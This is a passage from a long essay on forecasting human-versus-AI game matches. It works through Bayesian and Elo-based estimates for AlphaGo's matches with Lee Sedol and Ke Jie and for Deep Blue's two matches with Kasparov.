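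Lee Chang-ho drew much the same inference in a comment that the British Go Association republished from Korean sources. He believed DeepMind had challenged Lee Sedol because it thought AlphaGo had a chance, but he still expected Lee Sedol to win. These views are compatible, since a developer might be happy to play a match it had a 30% chance of winning.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the challenge should change a forecast. It works with odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

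odds after the challenge = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier DeepMind would be to issue such a challenge if AlphaGo was going to win than if it was going to lose. A forecast of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, so raising it to 50% takes a ratio of 19. Raising it to the user's 25% takes a ratio of a little over 6, and raising it to the crowd's 65% takes about 35.

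| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| 3 | 14% | 43% | 67% |
| 6 | 24% | 60% | 80% |
| 19 | 50% | 83% | 93% |

A ratio of 19 is very hard to reach. If a developer with a winning program would issue this challenge 60% of the time, a developer with a losing program would have to issue it no more than about 3% of the time. But DeepMind had good reasons to play even if it expected to lose.

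One reason was publicity. Google DeepMind expected journalists to point out that many people thought Google would be "the winner anyway", because the match would strengthen its position in AI. It also expected them to ask whether it would challenge Lee again if AlphaGo lost. Defeat would still have done DeepMind some harm. Silver told Nature, in comments that Scientific American reprinted, that the team had a lot of reputation riding on the match and would be very disappointed to lose.

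The million-dollar prize is weaker evidence of DeepMind's confidence than it looks. Lee would get the money if he won, and UNICEF and charities for science education and Go would get it if AlphaGo won. Google would not get it back in either case, so DeepMind could offer it without expecting to win. Even if Google could have kept the money after a win, a 65% chance of winning rather than a 5% chance would have saved it $600,000 on average, which is very little for a company that had made DeepMind its largest European acquisition.

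The early date is better evidence, because a developer who expected to lose in March could have waited two months without giving up much. But competition from Facebook's Go program gave DeepMind a reason to hurry, whatever its chances of winning.

DeepMind could also have been wrong about AlphaGo, as developers sometimes are about their programs. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, for example, lost to professionals in August 2018. The challenge is only evidence of what DeepMind believed, so outsiders can't learn more from it about AlphaGo's strength than DeepMind learned from its internal tests.

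Suppose internal tests look good for 90% of programs that go on to win and 30% of programs that go on to lose. If a developer issues a challenge if and only if its tests look good, the challenge has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a forecast of 5% to 14%. If the developer also values publicity, and issues a challenge 80% of the time after good tests and 20% of the time after bad ones, the ratio falls to about 1.9 and the forecast rises only to 9%. These percentages are made up, but raising the forecast to 50% would require a ratio of 19, and getting near that would take far more reliable tests and a developer far less interested in publicity.

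Jean-Pierre was therefore wrong to give DeepMind's behaviour almost no weight, but correcting this would have raised his forecast only from 5% to 10% and improved his Brier score only from 0.90 to 0.81. His starting point mattered more. Someone who allowed for a wide range of improvements and began at 40% would have ended up at about 57% to 67% on the same evidence, close to the crowd's forecast.

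Hassabis's public confidence should be treated similarly. In mid-February, according to GeekWire, he told a scientific meeting in Washington that Go players gave AlphaGo less than a 5% chance, but "what they don't realize is how much our system has improved". The head of a company promoting a match will usually sound confident, and Lee sounded confident too, so confidence alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

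Hassabis's remark about improvement was more useful, because he had seen the internal tests and the match would soon reveal any large exaggeration. But it would also have been true if AlphaGo had gained only 200 points, which would have left it well behind Lee on the January ratings. The remark and DeepMind's decision to play in March were based on the same tests, so a forecaster who had already raised the estimate because of the early date should not have raised it by the same amount again because Hassabis sounded sure.

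The 50:50 estimate in DeepMind's press document was more informative than either because it was an actual probability, though it may have been diplomatic modesty. If the team did think the match was even after seeing its own tests, outsiders had little reason to conclude from the team's behaviour that AlphaGo was a strong favourite.

### Ke Jie in 2017

AlphaGo's next major match was against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen in May 2017. This time outsiders hardly needed to infer AlphaGo's strength from DeepMind's behaviour, because the new version, AlphaGo Master, had just beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Hassabis had announced it on 4 January, and more official games were expected to follow, according to Morris (2017).

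Sixty straight wins are much stronger evidence than five. A player with a 95% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of about 510 points, will win 60 in a row about one time in twenty. By the same standard, the 5–0 win over Fan was compatible with a lead of only 35 points.

The online games were fast, however, which put the humans at a disadvantage. In a preview for the University of Alberta, the computer scientists Martin Müller, Ryan Hayward and Paul Lu noted that the players had at most a minute a move. That is enough for professionals in most positions but not in unusual ones, and AlphaGo had usually created an unusual position early. Ke would have hours to think. He could also study all 60 games, whereas Lee had only ten early ones to study. The three scientists still considered Ke the underdog and expected AlphaGo to be even stronger than in January.

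In *AlphaGo vs. AlphaGo*, a discussion of games that DeepMind released in May 2017, one forum member allowed for the fast pace of Master's games and estimated its rating at 3800 at the very least, probably a couple of hundred points higher, with Ke at about 3600. A lead of 200 points gives AlphaGo a 76% chance of winning each game and an 85% chance of winning a three-game match. A lead of 400 raises its chance of winning the match to 98%. AlphaGo's unknown improvement since January therefore mattered much less than its unknown improvement before the Lee match had. The match would have been even only if the new version were hundreds of points weaker than the old one, or if Ke gained hundreds from preparation and extra time.

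DeepMind later rated Master at 4858. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) put Ke at about 3700, more than 1100 points lower. The real gap may well have been smaller, because Silver and colleagues used the matches against Fan and Lee to tie their scale to humans, but not Master's own games against professionals.

AlphaGo beat Ke by half a point in the first game. Fortune's *Google's AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017) reports that it took a decisive 2–0 lead on 25 May. It then won the third game. AlphaGo often gave up points when it was safely ahead, so the narrow margin in the first game did not mean that Ke had come close to winning.

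In Metaculus' *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017), the final forecast of 181 people put the chance at 1%, and no human did. The question opened on 8 January, after the 60 wins, and closed at the end of the year. DeepMind retired AlphaGo after the match with Ke, according to a history reproduced by O'Reilly, so 1% was an easy forecast for the last seven months. Metaculus gave the crowd a score of 89.5 for the whole period. If the site used its usual logarithmic scale, on which a 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one 100, a constant forecast of 7% would have earned the same score. The crowd was probably less certain before the match than the final 1% suggests.

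During the summit, AlphaGo also played a team of five professionals. In Metaculus' *OK, fine, can FIVE human Go masters defeat AlphaGo?* (2017), 17 forecasters gave the team a 15% chance of winning, and the team lost. The forecasters had less evidence than for Ke's match, because the 60 online games did not show how much five players would gain by working together.

When Ke played his match, DeepMind had not disclosed AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced it in *AlphaGo Zero* on 18 October. DeepMind rated it at 5185, 327 points above Master, and it beat Master by 89 games to 11 under the time limits used in Seoul. An undisclosed gain of 327 points would raise a program's chance of winning a game against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 87%. Added to a 400-point lead over Ke, the same gain would raise AlphaGo's chance only from 91%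 to about 98.5%.

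## Calculating the chance of winning when the improvement is unknown

A forecaster who doesn't know how much an AI has improved can still calculate its chance of winning. They can rate the old version, assign a probability to each possible improvement, calculate the chance of winning for each, and average the results, weighted by those probabilities. Most of the difficulty is in judging how likely a large improvement is.

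The example throughout is AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. The old version is rated 3144, the figure DeepMind later published, and Lee is rated 3520, which is between his January and March ratings on GoRatings.

### Rating the old version

The usual way to rate a player from a set of results is to find the rating at which the player's expected score equals the actual score. Ismail (2023), in *Performance rating in chess, tennis, and other contexts*, points out that this method gives no finite rating after a perfect score. FIDE, the international chess federation, therefore adds 800 points to the opponents' average rating after any perfect score, regardless of the number of games. Ismail instead picks the rating at which the player would have had a 75% chance of the perfect score. For five wins, that is 491 points above the opponents' average rating.

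With Fan Hui rated 2908, FIDE's rule gives the October version of AlphaGo a rating of 3708, and Ismail's gives it 3399. Ismail's 75% threshold is itself a convention. A threshold of 50% would give 3239, and one of 5% would give 2942.

The answers vary so much because five wins rule out low ratings but not high ones. If p is the chance of winning one game, the chance of a sweep is p⁵, which keeps rising as the program gets stronger. A version rated 3144 would sweep Fan 32% of the time, and one as strong as Lee would do so 86% of the time. AlphaGo's result in the formal games alone was therefore 2.7 times as likely at Lee's level as at a rating of 3144.

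The two informal losses provide the missing upper limit on AlphaGo's strength. A version as strong as Lee would lose exactly two games in five to Fan less than 1% of the time, compared with 21% for a version rated 3144. The informal result is therefore 28 times as likely for the weaker version, and the ratio for all ten games together is about ten to one. A forecaster who thinks AlphaGo was worse at fast play should give the losses less weight. Even with full weight on every game, the standard error is about 140 rating points, so the true gap between AlphaGo and Fan could easily have been that much larger or smaller.

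### From one game to five

Without any improvement, AlphaGo would have started the match 376 points behind Lee, which gives it a 10% chance of winning each game. If q is the chance of losing a game, so that q = 1 − p, its chance of winning at least three games out of five is:

match probability = p³(1 + 3q + 6q²)

The three terms in the bracket cover the ways AlphaGo can reach a third win. It can win the first three games, lose one of the first three and win the fourth (three possible orders), or lose two of the first four and win the fifth (six possible orders). Google announced that the players would complete all five games whatever the score, but games after the third win cannot change who wins the match.

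If AlphaGo has a 10% chance of winning each game, the formula gives it about a 1% chance of winning the match. If it gained 595 rating points, as DeepMind later estimated, it would lead Lee by 219 points and have a 78% chance of winning each game and a 92% chance of winning the match. A five-game match therefore magnifies the effect of a difference in strength, and the forecast depends heavily on whether the new version is rated above or below Lee.

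### Averaging over the possible improvements

Suppose a forecaster in January 2016 expected AlphaGo to gain 200 points, with a standard deviation of 250. If the possible gains follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the gain has about a two-in-three chance of falling between −50 and 450. The table divides the curve into five bands and uses one typical gain for each.

| Improvement | Probability | Rating gap | Chance per game | Match probability | Contribution to forecast |
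|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −300 | 7% | −676 | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| −50 | 24% | −426 | 8% | 0.4% | 0.1 points |
| 200 | 38% | −176 | 27% | 12.2% | 4.7 points |
| 450 | 24% | 74 | 60% | 69.1% | 16.7 points |
| 700 | 7% | 324 | 87% | 98.0% | 6.5 points |

Each contribution is the probability of an improvement multiplied by the probability of winning the match with that improvement. The contributions add up to 28%, or 27% with narrower bands. More than four-fifths of the total comes from the last two rows, although those gains have less than a one-in-three chance of happening. The negative gains hardly affect the total, because AlphaGo was almost certain to lose even if it hadn't changed.

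The chance of winning the match has to be calculated for each possible improvement and then averaged. Using only the expected gain of 200 gives 12%, less than half the right answer, because it leaves out the cases in which AlphaGo overtook Lee. Averaging AlphaGo's chance of winning a single game gives 32%, and putting that into the match formula gives 20%, which is also too low. The formula assumes the games are independent, which is true only once both players' strengths are fixed. If AlphaGo has improved a lot, it will have that improvement in all five games.

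A shortcut gives nearly the same results as the full calculation for a five-game match:

match probability ≈ Φ(m / √(s² + 150²))

Here m is the expected rating gap on match day, s is its standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which most spreadsheets can calculate. The 150 accounts for luck over five games. In the example, m is −176 and s is 250, so the fraction is −0.60 and the chance of winning is again 27%.

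As the forecaster becomes less sure about the improvement, s increases, which brings the shortcut's fraction closer to zero and the match probability closer to 50%.

| Standard deviation of the improvement | Forecast if the expected gain is 200 | Forecast if the expected gain is 595 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 92% |
| 100 | 17% | 89% |
| 250 | 27% | 77% |
| 400 | 34% | 70% |

Uncertainty therefore raises the weaker-looking side's chance of winning, but it does not by itself make the match even. In the same thread as seigenblues, forum member sparky314 thought the October evidence favoured Lee but voted "too close to call" because nobody could tell how much the program would improve in five more months. Under the assumptions in the table, those views give a forecast of 27% or 34%, and reaching 50% would require a larger expected improvement.

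The calculation should also include uncertainty about the two players' starting strengths. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 250 points for the improvement, 140 for the old version's rating and 100 for Lee's form on the day give a total of about 300. Using 300 instead of 250 raises the forecast only from 27% to 30%.

An error in the ratings that shifts the whole gap affects the forecast more. The GoRatings figures for March raised Fan's rating, and with it AlphaGo's, which shrinks the October version's deficit to 244 points. With the same assumptions about the improvement, the forecast becomes 44%. A forecaster could therefore have studied AlphaGo's rate of progress at length and still been badly wrong because they used an old rating for Fan.

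A wide spread in AlphaGo's possible strength affects the likely score as well as the winner. Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that AlphaGo's strength was unlikely to land close to Lee's, because DeepMind had fixed the date in advance instead of waiting until AlphaGo seemed just good enough to play him. During the first game, Yudkowsky had written that a 3–2 result, for either player, would surprise him most.

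Between equal players, a five-game match ends 3–2 about 62% of the time. With an expected gain of 200 and a standard deviation of 250, the chance falls to 31%, so Yudkowsky was right that a 3–2 result becomes less likely. But a result with a 31% chance would not be very surprising, and it takes a standard deviation of 1000 to lower the chance to about 11%. Such a large standard deviation fits his view that an AI is usually either far weaker or far stronger than a person and spends little time in between. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he acknowledged that the range in which a program is partly superhuman but still beatable might be wider than he had thought.

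### What a low forecast assumes

The same calculation can be used in reverse to work out what a forecast implies about AlphaGo's improvement. If AlphaGo had gained 376 points or more, it would have been at least as strong as Lee and had at least a 50% chance of winning the match. Anyone who gave it a 5% chance, as Jean-Pierre did, could therefore put no more than a 10% probability on a gain that large. For a gain of 595 points or more, which would have given AlphaGo at least a 92% chance of winning, the limit is a little over 5%. These limits hold for any distribution, not only a bell curve.

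If we use a bell curve for AlphaGo's improvement, we can calculate what someone must assume to forecast a 5% chance of winning. With a standard deviation of 100 points, they must expect a gain of about 75 points. With a standard deviation of 250, they must expect AlphaGo to get about 100 points worse. A person who gave 5% and also claimed to have little idea what DeepMind had done since October was therefore being inconsistent. Even an expected gain of zero, with a standard deviation of 250, gives a forecast of 10%, which is where Jean-Pierre started.

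With a standard deviation of 250 points, the crowd's 65% forecast implies an expected gain of about 490 points in five months, so the forecasters also needed a positive reason to expect rapid progress.

### Where the distribution can come from

The longest record of programs gaining on people comes from chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the best program's rating as about 800 in 1957 and 2902 in 2006, when it passed the highest human rating, an average gain of 43 points a year. AI Impacts could not trace the source of the 1957 figure, but starting later gives a similar pace. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the top program's 1984 rating as 1631, from the Swedish association that also rated the 2006 program. This implies an average gain of 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006.

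At those rates, a program would gain 18 to 24 points in five months and need between six and a half and nine years to close the 376-point gap. A forecaster who used only these rates would give AlphaGo about a 1% chance of winning.

Progress in Go looks just as slow. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. In image classification, however, computers took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one, according to AI Impacts (2020).

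The average rate of improvement over decades is a poor guide to one project's progress over five months, because it combines long stretches of little progress with occasional jumps. AlphaGo's results against other programs showed that Go was in the middle of a jump, but it was unclear whether the jump would be over by October. A forecaster can account for this by using two distributions, one for each case. For example, ordinary progress might add 20 points to AlphaGo's rating, giving it a 1% chance of winning the match. A continued jump might add 500 points, with a standard deviation of 250, giving it a 66% chance.

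If the two cases are equally likely, the forecast is 34%. A forecast of 5% implies that the jump had only about a 6% chance of continuing, while the crowd's 65% implies that it was almost certain to continue. The figures for the two cases are invented, but they separate the historical question of how often rapid progress stops suddenly from the question of how fast AlphaGo would improve if its progress did not stop.

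A program's own past rate of improvement is more relevant than its field's, when outsiders can see it. In January 2016 the only public evidence of AlphaGo's rate was pookpooi's comparison, which suggested a rise of about six amateur ranks between February and October 2015. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank on the KGS server with roughly 230 rating points, so six ranks would be nearly 1,400 points in eight months. Even at half that pace, AlphaGo would have passed Lee by March. This estimate is very rough, partly because the ranks may not be evenly spaced at the top, but it pointed to a large gain.

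DeepMind's later ratings show successive gains of 595, 1119 and 327 points between its published versions. The first two gains each average more than 110 points a month. Nobody outside DeepMind could have used these figures before October 2017. They probably overstate how fast other AI systems improve, because developers announce the versions that worked. A project that made no progress in five months is less likely to publish a rating.

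### Estimating the gain from computing power

Experiments on smaller games suggest another approach, estimating how much more computing a developer has used. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks learned through AlphaZero, a DeepMind method that relies entirely on self-play. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and had the snapshots play about 700 million games against one another on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

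Between random and perfect play, the best rating for a given amount of training computation rose by about 500 points with each tenfold increase in computation. A program with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two-thirds of their games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports the same kind of relationship in Connect Four and Pentago, where ratings rose in proportion to the logarithm of computation.

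Jones compares the Hex result to a game of chance in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with n draws beats a player with m draws with probability n/(n + m), so its odds of winning are n to m. Drawing ten times as many numbers therefore adds exactly 400 Elo points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a study of AI agents built on language models, uses the same 400 points as a baseline. A steeper curve means that an agent uses extra computation better than repeated independent attempts would, and a shallower one means that it does worse.

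If each tenfold increase in computation added 400 to 500 points, AlphaGo needed roughly six to nine times as much computation to equal Lee's rating, and 15 to 31 times as much to gain 595 points. If DeepMind had doubled AlphaGo's training by running the same machines for longer, AlphaGo would have gained 120 to 150 points and had a 5% to 7% chance of winning the match. Jean-Pierre's forecast was therefore about right for a developer that carried on as before, but too low for one that could multiply its effort several times, as Google could.

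A rule from small boards may not hold for Go. AlphaGo's gain from extra processors during play had already fallen to about 40 points per doubling, a third or less of what the Hex results would suggest for extra training. Jones also found that each network eventually stopped improving, and the best rating kept rising only because larger networks surpassed smaller ones. Firebrand had asked on the forum whether AlphaGo had already learned about as much as it could. The answer depended partly on whether DeepMind would build a larger network, which it did.

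Extrapolating from computation also leaves out new methods, which can matter more than computation. In a later experiment, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero needed only 36 hours of training to overtake the version that beat Lee, which had trained for several months.

### Why gains in self-play may not carry over to people

All these estimates have the same weakness as DeepMind's internal tests because they come mostly from games between programs. The Elo system assumes strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C by a correspondingly larger margin. Jones calls this the system's central limitation and gives rock-paper-scissors as a game in which Elo ratings are useless.

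Grace relies on transitivity to determine when AI became superhuman at Go. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 against the version that had played Ke Jie. Grace infers that AlphaGo Zero would beat Ke in more than half of games if the older version would have beaten him in more than 11%. AlphaGo Zero very likely would win more than half, because the older version had won all three of its games against Ke. But the inference works only if AlphaGo Zero's whole advantage over the older version carries over to a human opponent.

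Some of the measured advantage can also be luck. While training AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far and adopted it only if it won more than 55%. They set the threshold above 50% to avoid choosing networks by chance, but a network no better than the old one would still pass about 2% of the time. A developer who added up the winning margins from many such tests would mistake some luck for improvement.

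Much of AlphaGo's measured improvement may not have carried over. If the rumoured internal rating of 4500 was real, the gain in DeepMind's published rating was only 44% of the gain it had measured.

How much of a measured gain carries over to the match can affect the forecast more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose DeepMind had announced before the match that its internal tests showed a gain of 600 points. AlphaGo would have had a 93% chance of beating Lee if the whole gain carried over, and a 30% chance if only half did. A forecaster who thought these two cases equally likely would say 62%, close to the crowd's forecast without any announcement.

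### Updating during the match

Once play begins, each game provides evidence about the new version's strength, which stays much the same for the rest of the match. The first game is especially informative because it is that version's first public result. Rating systems for people also account for uncertainty about a player's strength. The system Glickman describes in *Glicko-boost* gives each player a second number, the ratings deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. Ratings with a large deviation usually change more after a result.

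In the worked example, the forecast starts at 27%. If AlphaGo wins the first game, a large improvement becomes more probable, and the forecast rises to 63%. A second win raises it to 89%. If AlphaGo loses the first game instead, the forecast falls to 11%.

A second forecaster also starts at 27%, but is certain that AlphaGo has a 37.5% chance of winning each game. If AlphaGo wins the first game, this forecaster's estimate rises to 48%, only because AlphaGo now needs two more wins instead of three. The first forecaster's estimate rises 15 points more because the win also gives that forecaster information about how strong AlphaGo is.

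The effect is larger for a sceptic who was very uncertain at the start. A forecaster who expected no gain, with a standard deviation of 250, would raise AlphaGo's chance of winning from 10% to 42% after a single loss by Lee. The superforecaster who gave AlphaGo 8% on Good Judgment Open planned to watch for this and said the first game would be "telling", but noted that changing a forecast so late would hardly affect the score for the question.

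With AlphaGo leading 2–0, the Metaculus crowd gave Lee a 25% chance of winning any of the remaining games. A useful comparison is a forecaster who knew nothing before the match and considered every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After two wins, the probability density for p is 3p². The chance that AlphaGo wins three more is then the average of p³ over that density:

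∫₀¹ 3p² · p³ dp = 1/2

So the uninformed forecaster gives Lee a 50% chance of winning at least one of the remaining three games. The same result comes from calculating one game at a time. After two wins, AlphaGo's chance of winning the third game is 3/4. If it keeps winning, its chance rises to 4/5 in the fourth game and 5/6 in the fifth. Multiplying the three gives AlphaGo a 1/2 chance of winning them all. Using 3/4 for every game would give 42%, because that leaves out the evidence each further win would add about AlphaGo's strength.

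The same reasoning gives Lee a 5% chance of coming back to win the match. Cubing his 1/4 chance in the third game would give less than 2%. Assuming the players were equal and ignoring the first two games would give 12.5%.

A forecaster who started from a uniform prior would have needed to see AlphaGo win eight straight games, not two, to reach Metaculus's 25% chance that Lee would win at least one of the last three. The crowd knew more than that forecaster, but its earlier forecast doesn't explain the difference. Someone who began at 65% for AlphaGo, with a standard deviation of 250 for its improvement, would still have given Lee a 47% chance of winning at least one of those games.

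The forecasters must have either relied on something besides the score, such as how AlphaGo had played, or been more confident than the score justified. They also disagreed a good deal. Metaculus displayed a range of 10% to 59% beside the 25%, so a forecast of 50% was not unusual.

Professionals' comments on the first two games were a good reason to think AlphaGo was stronger than Lee overall, but two wins gave little information about rare weaknesses. If such weaknesses appeared in one game in five, as Silver had estimated, and AlphaGo lost every game in which they appeared, Lee had a 49% chance of winning at least one of the last three games, even if he could not win any other way.

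## Deep Blue and Libratus: machines that lost first and then won

AlphaGo had beaten a weaker player before it met Lee Sedol, but two other AI projects lost to humans before their best-known wins. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and beat him in May 1997. Claudico, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to four professionals in 2015, and Libratus, a later program from the same group, beat four professionals in January 2017. Before each win, experts or bookmakers expected the humans to win again.

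A defeat can be more useful for forecasting than a win over a weaker opponent. Deep Blue had already played its rematch opponent, so its score measured the rating gap directly, whereas AlphaGo's forecasters had to rely on Fan Hui's rating.

### What the 1996 score implied

Kasparov won the first match 4–2, with three wins, two draws and one loss. Deep Blue scored a third of the points, which corresponds to a rating about 120 points below his. AlphaGo's October version was about 376 points behind Lee, so Deep Blue needed a much smaller improvement to equal its opponent than AlphaGo did.

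Six games give only a rough estimate of the rating gap. The standard error is about 120 points, as large as the estimate, so Deep Blue could easily have been 240 points weaker than Kasparov or equally strong.

One decision by Deep Blue's operators accounts for about half of the estimated gap. With the match tied 2–2, Kasparov offered a draw early in the fifth game. The operators refused, and Kasparov won that game and the next. In *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Horgan's interview with the team three weeks later, the programmer Joseph Hoane called the refusal their only human error. If they had accepted the draw and still lost the sixth game, the score would have been 3.5–2.5 and the estimated gap only −58.

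The order of the results suggested the opposite, because Kasparov lost the first game and then scored four points from the next five, which on its own implies a gap of about −240. According to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the consensus was that his dominance would have kept growing if the match had continued. IBM's team was less sure. Hoane told Horgan that Kasparov might already have learned everything he could, and the team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, thought Kasparov might have grown tired and nervous.

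The table shows what different gaps would mean in a six-game match, assuming that 40% of games are draws. Kasparov and Deep Blue drew five of the twelve games in their two matches.

| Rating gap | Deep Blue wins | Tie | Kasparov wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −120 | 8% | 11% | 81% |
| −60 | 21% | 18% | 62% |
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 60 | 62% | 18% | 21% |

A forecaster who treated −120 as exact would have given an unchanged Deep Blue an 8% chance of winning a rematch. Allowing for the standard error raises this to about 18%, because the machine might have been better than its score. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's predecessor, made the same point when he told Horgan that the team could win next time "even with the same machine".

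### What IBM changed

Schaeffer and Plaat write that before the rematch, outsiders knew only two things about the new version: IBM had remade its chess chips, and it had employed the grandmaster Joel Benjamin full-time since August 1996 to test the program and develop its chess knowledge. IBM also said the new version was twice as fast and examined about 200 million positions a second.

Monty Newborn, a computer scientist who organised the first match and officiated at the second, told Comeau in *On the scene with Deep Blue II* that the 1996 match put Deep Blue's rating at 2700 and Kasparov's at around 2800. He said that doubling Deep Blue's speed had probably added at least 60 points. That would leave Deep Blue about 40 points behind, with a 26% chance of winning the rematch and a 19% chance of tying it, not counting anything Benjamin had contributed.

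The historical pace of computer chess suggests a similar gain. Programs improved by 43 to 58 points a year on long-run averages, which include some years after the match. At that rate, a program would gain 54 to 73 points in the 15 months between the two matches. That would close about half of Deep Blue's gap, whereas a forecast from the same averages gave AlphaGo almost no chance against Lee.

IBM could also have made Deep Blue stronger without any new ideas. Tan told Horgan that in 1996 the team had used a computer with 32 processing nodes, although IBM had one with 128 in the same building. Using it would have meant stopping all the other research there. If four times as many nodes had made Deep Blue four times as fast, it would have gained 120 points by Newborn's rule, the whole estimated gap. In the end, IBM used 32 nodes again.

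Even Deep Blue's speed was hard to establish from the press. *Mind-bending* (Keene, 1997), a preview published in April, credited the new version with 1,000 million positions a second, five times IBM's figure. By Newborn's rule, that error adds about 140 points, so a forecaster who relied on speed alone could have mistakenly made Deep Blue the favourite.

Deep Blue also improved in ways other than speed. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, describes the chip in the rematch as a major revision of the one that played in 1996. After the rematch, Schaeffer and Plaat learned that several other grandmasters had tested the program. Gerry Tesauro, an IBM researcher known for his backgammon program, had helped tune its evaluation function, the part that scores a position. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that IBM had made its biggest advances in this function, especially for the kinds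 of position that computers usually played badly. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) later listed the evaluation function among the reasons for Deep Blue's success, along with the chips, parallel processing, deeper search of promising lines and a database of grandmaster games.

Suppose a forecaster in April 1997 expected Deep Blue to be 60 points weaker than Kasparov and gave its improvement since the first match a standard deviation of 100 points. Adding the uncertainty from the first match brings the total standard deviation to about 155 points. Deep Blue would then have had about a 32% chance of winning and a 12% chance of a tie, making Kasparov a modest favourite at about 56%.

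### What people expected

Most experts were more confident than that. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, they predicted that Kasparov would score at least four of the six points. He had scored four in 1996, so they were predicting that Deep Blue would do no better than it had then.

They had some reason to, because Kasparov had been improving too. He had just scored 8.5 out of 11 at Linares, one of the strongest tournaments, beating the players who finished second to sixth, and his rating had reached a record 2820. If a machine gains 60 rating points while its opponent gains 40, the gap closes by only 20. Newborn also expected Kasparov to be tougher the second time, partly because he would learn from the first match.

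On 2 May, the day before the first game, Hartston (1997) called Kasparov "still a clear favourite" in *Go for its plug, Garry!* But he also expected faster processors to overtake Kasparov within a couple of years. If speed doubles every 18 months, as he assumed, and each doubling adds 60 rating points, a two-year lead is only about 80 points. Against that lead, Deep Blue would have roughly a 16% chance of winning the match and the same chance of tying it. Hartston's two views are consistent, but the second makes an upset more likely than "clear favourite" suggests.

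IBM's team was more optimistic. Saunders (1997), in *Deeper Blue?*, reported in January that Tan and his colleagues thought they had a better chance this time. They had results from private tests, but their earlier optimism had been unreliable. Campbell told Horgan that before the 1996 match he had felt strongly that Deep Blue would be as good as Kasparov. In 1990, Hsu, Campbell and two colleagues had published a graph that many people took as predicting a rating of 3200 by 1992. Campbell said that readers had overlooked the conditions attached to it, though Tan admitted that the project had taken longer than expected.

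IBM's willingness to play again, like DeepMind's challenge to Lee, was weak evidence that the machine would win, because the company could benefit even from losing. IBM estimated that the 1996 match, which it lost, had brought it more than $250 million of free publicity.

Kasparov won the first game of the rematch, and Schaeffer and Plaat recall that everyone then seemed to predict a rout. That reaction was reasonable, since on the assumptions above the loss cut Deep Blue's chance of winning the match from 32% to roughly 10%. Benjamin was disappointed because his tests had convinced him that Deep Blue could play much better than it had in that game, which outsiders had no way of knowing. Deep Blue won the second game, and by 6 May some people in the chess world were wondering whether the odds now favoured the machine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Taking on Deep Blue*.

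### How much the rematch result showed

The next three games were draws. Deep Blue won the sixth and took the match 3.5–2.5. That score implies a lead of about 58 points over Kasparov, with a standard error of about 100. This was a gain of about 180 points from the 1996 match, with a standard error of about 155. If neither side had changed, luck would produce a gain at least that large about one time in eight.

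A few moves could have changed the outcome. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, as people analysing it on the internet soon discovered. If he had drawn that game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. In the sixth game he made a well-known mistake on his seventh move, probably by playing two moves in the wrong order, and resigned after 19 moves.

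Kasparov's poor form could explain the result even if Deep Blue had not improved. Regan estimated that Kasparov played about 200 points below his usual level against Deep Blue. If that holds for the rematch, Kasparov played at about 2620 and Deep Blue, with a 58-point lead, at about 2680, slightly below Newborn's rating for the 1996 version. However, Schaeffer and Plaat found that Deep Blue made fewer and less serious errors than in 1996, which suggests that it had improved. They also thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to take his chances, so they did not conclude that Deep Blue was now better than the best humans.

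### Preparing for a version nobody had seen

Not knowing how much Deep Blue had improved also affected how well Kasparov played. He prepared by following the accepted advice for beating computers, which was to play slowly, avoid early confrontation and wait for strategic mistakes. Schaeffer and Plaat say he refused to believe Deep Blue could play much better than commercial chess programs. His approach worked in the first game. In the second, he chose a closed position of the kind computers were thought to handle badly, and Deep Blue outplayed him. Kasparov later wrote that the defeat had left a scar in his memory and kept him from concentrating fully in the remaining games.

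Kasparov had little else to prepare from. A smaller version called Deep Blue Junior had toured the country playing exhibition games, but IBM prepared the full machine in secret. Benjamin, meanwhile, could study everything Kasparov had published or played.

After the match, Kasparov challenged IBM to ten more games. He wanted an independent organiser, and he wanted to see in advance the records of ten games Deep Blue had played against a neutral player or another computer, with his representative present. He also complained that IBM had not given him complete printouts of the machine's calculations during the match. Schaeffer and Plaat agreed that he had a point about the organiser, because IBM was paying all the supposedly impartial people involved, but they added that the same arrangement had not bothered him in 1996, when he won.

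*Blue funk* (Keene, 1997) reported in October that IBM had refused to play again and had retired Deep Blue. Kasparov did not blame secrecy alone. He wrote that he had accepted the conditions and that the loss was his own fault.

### Changing the program between games

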